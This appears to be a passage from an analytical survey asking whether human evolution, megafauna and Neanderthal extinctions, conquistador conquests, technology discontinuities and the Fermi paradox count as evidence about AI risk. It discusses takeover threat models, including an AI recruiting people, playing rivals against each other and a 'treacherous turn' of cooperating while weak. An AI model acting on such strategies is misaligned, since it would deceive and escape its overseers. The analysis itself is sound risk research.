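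Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large network and keep what it learns. To recreate the jump in human abilities, Pope says, they would have to build a learner inside their training process, give it billions of times more optimizing power than the process around it, and leave it unsupervised. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner loop as in the outer, but later work performed about as well with almost none of the inner loop. Pope concludes that human evolution is no evidence about how fast AI will advance and shouldn't be used even as an illustration.

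Critics dispute this account of human evolution because many animals already pass on more than genes. They teach, imitate and send hormonal signals to their unborn young, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing, and these neurons seem to be a mechanism for learning by imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and evolution had already produced the means, it is odd that the gains went unrealized for so long. Perhaps the difference was culture itself, a second evolutionary process that took place in brains, moved much faster than genetic evolution, and led to fire, language and trade. A comparable process among AI systems might also take off abruptly.

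Pope's defenders can fairly answer that human knowledge accumulates, whereas a beaver's offspring inherit a dam but no way to improve its design. But that doesn't show what allowed knowledge to start accumulating. Some 10,000 generations of selection in a world shaped by culture have since altered human brains, so the talents people have today are a poor guide to what came first. Similarly, chihuahuas are friendlier than wolves because people bred them to be, so their friendliness isn't evidence that domestication began with unusually friendly wild ancestors.

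AI training may have a smaller version of the old limit, in which what an individual learned was lost when it died. GPT-4, the leading model when Pope wrote, could pick up a new idea from a user during a conversation but lost it by the next one. Removing this limit could cause a jump in capabilities.

The cause of the human jump is too uncertain for either Pope or his opponents to say whether AI shares it. Pope accepts that AI could advance very fast for other reasons, if AI systems help to improve AI or gather their own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to experiment on. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so forecasters can measure that feedback directly and need the analogy with human evolution less.

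### Human evolution on the six conditions

A single good example is enough to show that selection for one thing *can* produce a mind that seeks another, and humans are one. To support claims about how likely, large or sudden such a change would be in AI, human evolution would have to meet all six conditions for a past case to be evidence about a future one. The ratings below are judgements, like those for the three ancient climates.

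| Condition | Goals argument | Speed argument |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Partly | Doubtful |
| Cause and effect measurable | Poorly | Partly |
| Evidence independent of the theory | Poorly | Partly |
| Several varied cases | No | No |
| Differences correctable | No | No |
| No hidden outcomes | Partly | Partly |

The physics of carbon dioxide is the same now as it was in the distant past. For the argument about goals, the nearest equivalent is that a process that selects only on results can't distinguish between goals that produce the same results. This is true of both natural selection and gradient descent, but natural selection shapes behaviour through the genome, and AI training has no equivalent intermediate step. For the argument about speed, the mechanism behind the human case is unknown.

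Paleoclimate researchers can measure both cause and effect, giving the carbon dioxide of the last ice age in parts per million and its cooling in degrees. Nobody has a unit for how far human goals have moved from fitness. Cannell counts gene copies and judges humans a great success, while TekhneMakre judges them a failure compared with what they could have achieved. There is also no fossil record of our ancestors' motives. The speed argument has more measurable evidence, because skulls record brain size and tools help date the growth in ability.

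The human case can't independently test the idea that a trained system might have its own goals, because that idea came partly from thinking about humans. Hubinger and colleagues mention that an earlier name for such systems, "optimization daemons", arose in discussions of people and evolution. Describing selection as an optimizer with a target also assumes part of the conclusion, as Sotala's objection showed. The evidence for the human jump in ability has less of this problem, since archaeologists dated the tools without any theory of AI in mind.

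Human evolution provides only one case, rather than several varied ones. Consider the probability that a process like natural selection produces a mind whose goal differs from what the process selected for, and suppose that every value from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely before looking at any evidence. One such case raises the average estimate from 50 to 67 percent, but the 90 percent range runs from 22 to 97 percent. Even this calculation assumes that AI training and natural selection belong to the same class of processes, which is the point in dispute.

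Researchers could correct the Pliocene estimate for its warming pattern because an equation links climate feedbacks to sensitivity. For AI, no equation shows how much to adjust the probability of a mismatch for each difference from human evolution. Gradient descent reaches every parameter, which is a reason to lower the probability, while an AI might gain power far faster than humans did, which is a reason to raise it. Critics of the goals argument list the differences that favour AI developers and its defenders list those that don't, but nobody can calculate the net effect.

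**No hidden outcomes.** Only a species that survived could be judging this case, so human survival is only weak evidence that goals seldom drift so far that a species stops reproducing. Cannell concedes this observer selection effect, so he relies on the absence of ruins left by other intelligent species, which people could have discovered. However, ruins may not last tens of millions of years, and humanity's own extinct relatives are a more promising place to look for evidence.

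## Other proposed precedents for advanced AI

Some writers on AI use Neanderthals as a precedent in a different argument. They argue that a more capable species tends to displace a less capable one, even without hostility, by taking over the land and food the other needs, so people would be in the Neanderthals' position if AI systems became more capable than them. Other proposed precedents include the Spanish conquests, the history of technology and the apparent absence of aliens. These precedents support different claims, and none of them depends on whether training an AI resembles natural selection.

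### Displaced species

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading into Europe. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) write that our lineage probably drove some other human species extinct. They cite research that attributes the Neanderthals' extinction to competition.

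Many of the largest land mammals also died out as people spread across the world. Africa lost roughly a fifth of its genera (groups of related species) of land mammals weighing more than about 44 kilograms, and Eurasia lost a third. North America lost about 70 percent, South America 80 percent and Australia nearly 90 percent. The losses were smallest where animals had lived alongside humans longest, which suggests that humans played a large part in them.

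The main rival explanation is climate. In North America, most of the extinctions happened between about 13,000 and 11,000 years ago, when the ice age was ending and people had been there for only a few thousand years, so the timing fits both causes. There are few sites where people clearly killed the extinct species. In Eurasia, species disappeared thousands of years apart, often as their habitat shrank. Neanderthals faced a severe cold spell around the time they vanished, and some lived in such small, inbred groups that chance alone might have wiped them out.

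Climate alone does not easily explain the extinctions, because the Dome C ice core records several earlier deglaciations with similar temperature swings, and no comparable wave of extinctions accompanied them. Evidence from islands is clearer. People reached New Zealand around 1300, when the climate was changing little, and the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, were extinct within about two centuries. On Wrangel Island, off Siberia, mammoths survived for some 6,000 years after mainland mammoths disappeared. On most continents a combination of causes looks likely, but the share due to each is hard to determine. The same problem arises in the Pliocene, where gases and ice acted together and the record shows only their joint effect.

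Unlike human evolution, these extinctions provide many varied cases. But humans were the displacing species every time, so the cases all test the same cause. Capability also has no unit of measurement, and other factors clearly matter too, since cattle, dogs and rats have flourished alongside people. The largest difference from AI is that developers design, train and test their systems, while the moa had no such control over the people who hunted it. Developers keep this advantage only as long as they can understand and correct what they build.

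### Conquests by small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that a small group with a moderate advantage in technology and strategy can take over. He disputes the view that an AI could do so only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined, either by starting with the resources of a great power or by growing much faster than everyone else.

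In 1520 the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, where people were already considering rebelling against the Aztecs, and began a general uprising while smallpox killed people on all sides. According to Kokotajlo's essay, his forces at the final assault in May 1521 included about 1,000 Spaniards with 16 cannon and 13 boats, plus 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. After winning, the Spanish broke their treaties with the allies and took control of the whole region. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque captured several Indian Ocean ports for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511.

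Many historians would object that the small force didn't do most of the conquering. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up between 0.5 and 1.2 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlan, and their Tlaxcalan allies were fighting an old enemy. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war over the Inca throne. The Spanish also took much longer to gain control than the famous dates suggest. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572 and the last independent Maya kingdom in 1697.

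Disease is the other standard objection. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help the Portuguese in Asia, so it can't be the main explanation. A critic answered that Albuquerque took trading ports, not whole civilizations, and that difference seems to be a good measure of how much disease mattered. Where disease didn't favour Europeans, they mostly held only coasts and islands for centuries. In tropical Africa it worked against them, and most of the interior stayed independent until the late nineteenth century.

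The point about allies makes these cases poor evidence that a few outsiders can defeat a much larger force, but they are still decent evidence that a few outsiders can steer one. An AI might also recruit people and play rivals off against each other. Kokotajlo regards the betrayals as precedents for a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

These cases were also selected from successes. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived. Estimating how often such ventures succeed would require a list that includes the failures. Kokotajlo writes that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion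 hadn't changed.

### Abrupt jumps in technology

If the argument that AI's abilities may increase faster than developers can respond relies on human evolution, it has only one case to support it. The research group AI Impacts looked for more cases in the history of technology. It gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, some from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports on 38 measurable trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages.

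The group measured each jump by how many years early it came, compared with the previous trend. Suppose a trend stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. The group counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 "large". It called a jump "robust" if it judged the earlier trend regular enough for the new point to be a clear break from it.

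| | All jumps over 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, because some events affected more than one trend. The most striking was the atomic bomb. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. In 1945 the figure reached about 4,500 times, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The bomb drew on a newly discovered source of energy, took a huge investment, and needed a critical mass of material to work.

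Steady progress can produce a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved together, and when their range reached the width of the ocean in 1919, they crossed it about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone watching both trends could have predicted this jump. An AI that improved steadily might likewise suddenly become useful for some task, or dangerous, when it acquired the last skill the task required.

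A technology can also jump ahead of the trend on one measure but not on others. The first transatlantic telegraph put the speed of a short message more than 2,000 years ahead of its trend, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Even the atomic bomb wasn't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion, though that didn't make it less dangerous. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, and all other trends had 0.7.

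Two of the trends concerned AI. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network celebrated for its 2012 advance in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of the trend in that field. Neither trend is much evidence about present systems, which are far more general.

The base rate from the group's figures depends on how many trends are followed. Each trend averaged about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, so the chance of one in a given trend over 20 years is about 2 percent. If researchers followed 100 unrelated measures of AI for 20 years, they should expect two such jumps, and the chance of at least one would be 86 percent. Real measures of AI tend to move together, so the true chance for a set of them lies between 2 and 86 percent.

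The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers expected growth to follow. The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating along a hyperbola. This is one reason Grace expects many small errors in the results, though she trusts the broad outline.

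AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its rates of jumps are loose upper limits for technology in general. The study also found that 15 of the 38 trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. If that holds for AI, a jump would be a warning of further fast progress.

### The silence of the sky

Astronomers have searched for signs of technology beyond Earth for more than sixty years and found none. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many planets. One proposed answer is a *Great Filter*, a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a detectable civilization. Garrett (2024) suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI could be this barrier. He expects civilizations to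 develop superhuman AI well before they can live on several planets, so they would face its dangers while a single catastrophe could still destroy them.

Garrett puts this into the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of civilizations sending radio signals in our galaxy at one time. Star formation and the supply of suitable planets contribute a factor of about 0.1 a year. For the chance that such a planet produces life, then intelligence, then technology, he takes 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic. If each civilization lasts L years:

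N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

If L is 100 to 200 years, N is 1 or 2 and the silence is unsurprising, as it is under many other assumptions. Garrett notes that biologists suggest far smaller values for the second factor. If that factor is one in a million, N is only 0.1 even when civilizations last a million years. We therefore can't tell from the silence whether civilizations are short-lived or were rare from the start.

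Another problem with AI as the destroyer is that the machines might survive. Garrett himself says that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. AI can therefore explain the silence only if it usually ends along with its makers, for example in a nuclear war escalated by automated weapons. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) likewise points out that a filter has no bearing on the paradox if it comes after a civilization has built self-replicating probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accordingly places the decisive filter before AI systems can run industry in space by themselves.

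*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the silence. It argues that conscious machines would have colonized the universe, and that because nobody sees them doing so, machines will probably remain tools. If the silence is consistent with both deadly and harmless AI, it isn't much evidence for either.

Expanding machines might also prevent observers from evolving wherever they went. Every observer would then see no such machines nearby, even if they were common elsewhere. This is an observer selection effect, and researchers disagree about how much it should affect conclusions.

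### What survivors can infer from having survived

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have wiped them out. Their model has two numbers. P is the chance of a disaster, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Take 100 planets with P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Fifty have no eruption. Of the 50 that do, five still have survivors. Among the 55 planets with anyone left to look at the rocks, only five show an eruption:

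P(eruption, given survival) = PQ/(1 − P + PQ) = 0.05/0.55 = 0.09

The true chance is 5.5 times the estimate from the historical record. This factor grows without limit as the disaster gets deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates from the historical record are unreliable for events that would certainly have killed everyone. They call the region of unobservable disasters the *anthropic shadow*, and suggest that the absence of very large, recent impact craters on Earth may be an example.

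Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic and rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors would typically find if P were already known to be 0.5. Scientists have the reverse problem, because they know the record and want to find P. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which humanity survived. The probability of exactly this record is:

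If P is 1/2: 11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1 = 0.0005

If P is 1/11: 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1 = 0.039

The record is about 70 times more probable at the observed rate of 1 in 11 than at the supposedly corrected rate. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption is a factor in both calculations, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Thomas describes two effects that cancel. Long survival is evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare, but once survival is taken as given, the observed frequency suggests that the true rate is higher. He thinks Ćirković and colleagues consider only the second effect.

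Thomas also explains why the shadow seems convincing. Someone who fishes with a net with six-inch holes catches only large fish and learns nothing about small ones. But if an expert designed that net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. People should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have, even if they couldn't have had other evidence.

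Thomas expects one step in his argument to be controversial. He assumes that people should match their confidence to a known chance even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, which conflicts with some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. But rejecting this assumption would make ordinary reasoning about a coin toss depend on how the toss affected the future population, which is hard to accept. If he is right, Earth's long survival is better evidence that disasters such as runaway warming are rare than the selection effect seems to allow. The absence of alien machines near us would also be evidence that machines seldom spread through the galaxy, though it wouldn't explain why.

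### Why a long record of survival is silent on AI

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival to limit the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of lasting t years is:

P(survival) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so a higher risk is almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the limit of 1 in 87,000 falls to 1 in 870,000.

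Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether selection effects could have distorted these limits. In their simplest model, the ability to do science could arise by chance at any time. The correction was less than a factor of two, because survivors of a very dangerous world would have had to develop science early and would see a short record behind them. The limits became unreliable only if science required an almost fixed period nearly as long as the record. They find that implausible, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks no correction is needed even in that case.

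The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues name artificial general intelligence among possible new dangers. For a technology people have lived with for only ten years, the same formula and one-in-ten standard rule out only a yearly risk above about 20 percent. This calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful for a technology that becomes more capable every year.

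The Neanderthals show that a long survival record can be a poor guide to risk when something new arrives. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues date the split between their line and ours to 588,000 years ago, so the Neanderthals had survived for nearly 550,000 years when they went extinct. The formula would have put their yearly extinction risk below about 1 in 240,000. If modern humans caused their extinction, the Neanderthals could not have predicted it from that record.

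### The candidates on the six conditions

The table shows how well each of the four candidates meets the conditions for a past case to be evidence about a future one. As before, the ratings are judgements.

| Condition | Displaced species | Conquests | Technology jumps | Silent sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Partly: competition for resources, but AI has makers who can shape it | Doubtful: disease did much of the work | Partly: AI is also a technology, but an unusually general one | Unknown |
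| Cause and effect measurable | Poorly: capability has no unit | Partly: numbers of troops, roughly | Mostly | No: there is only an absence |
| Evidence independent of the theory | Mostly: bones and dates | Partly: the victors wrote many of the accounts | Mostly, apart from the choice of curve | Poorly: the result follows from assumed values |
| Several varied cases | Partly: many victims, one displacer | Partly: three cases from one era | Yes | No |
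| Differences correctable | No | No | Poorly | No |
| No hidden outcomes | Partly: small populations leave few traces | Poorly: all three are successes | Partly: a known bias towards jumps | No |

Of the four precedents, the technology study is the strongest, and it supports the most modest claim. Yet nobody can calculate how much to adjust even its rate for bridges and explosives when applying it to AI. The other three fail on the same condition, so combining them would not produce a probability of catastrophe the way combining imperfect climate records produces a range for climate sensitivity.

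### Whether AI catastrophe has a reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turn this difficulty into a general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can count past cases in a *reference class*, as insurers do with drivers from the same city, calculate the probability from a trusted theory, or rely on personal judgement backed by a good record of earlier forecasts. Asteroid risk allows a mixture of the first two, because researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would be catastrophic.

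Narayanan and Kapoor think that reference classes, theory and personal judgement all fail as ways to estimate the risk of human extinction caused by AI. People have offered animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They think no theory makes up for the lack of a suitable reference class. Judgements vary enormously, even among people who spent months trying to persuade one another in a 2022 tournament. The median estimate there of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records.

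A good forecasting record can't show who is right, because scoring rules barely penalize people who overestimate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

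*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) had already tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI using reference classes, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider hopeless. Different ways of choosing and combining classes gave a probability of extinction by 2070 of anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and a 5 to 60 percent chance of AI gaining control over the resources that people now control. The top of the extinction range is nearly 1,700 times the bottom, which lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. But even the bottom, spread over 47 years, is about 1 in 470,000 a year, which is above the tightest limit on the risk from all natural causes. If a precaution is worth taking at that level of risk, the case for it doesn't depend on a more exact figure.

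Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities help people say what they expect more precisely and reason about events that have no clear reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions on people who reasonably disagree, not to the forecasts as research. They also concede that having a reference class is a matter of degree.

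A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a stronger reply, which is that the uncertainty counts against confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that is also a claim about probabilities and needs the kind of evidence they say nobody has.

Another comment compares AI with climate change. Climate scientists can define a future in which nobody cuts emissions and measure policies against it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already make their systems more controllable in order to build products that work. A probability of catastrophe "without safety measures" may therefore apply only to AI systems that nobody would build.

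Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of measurable steps, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effects on jobs, where forecasters can build a track record. Records of AI misbehaviour from 2026 are also evidence, and they resemble thermometer data because they come from the AI systems themselves.
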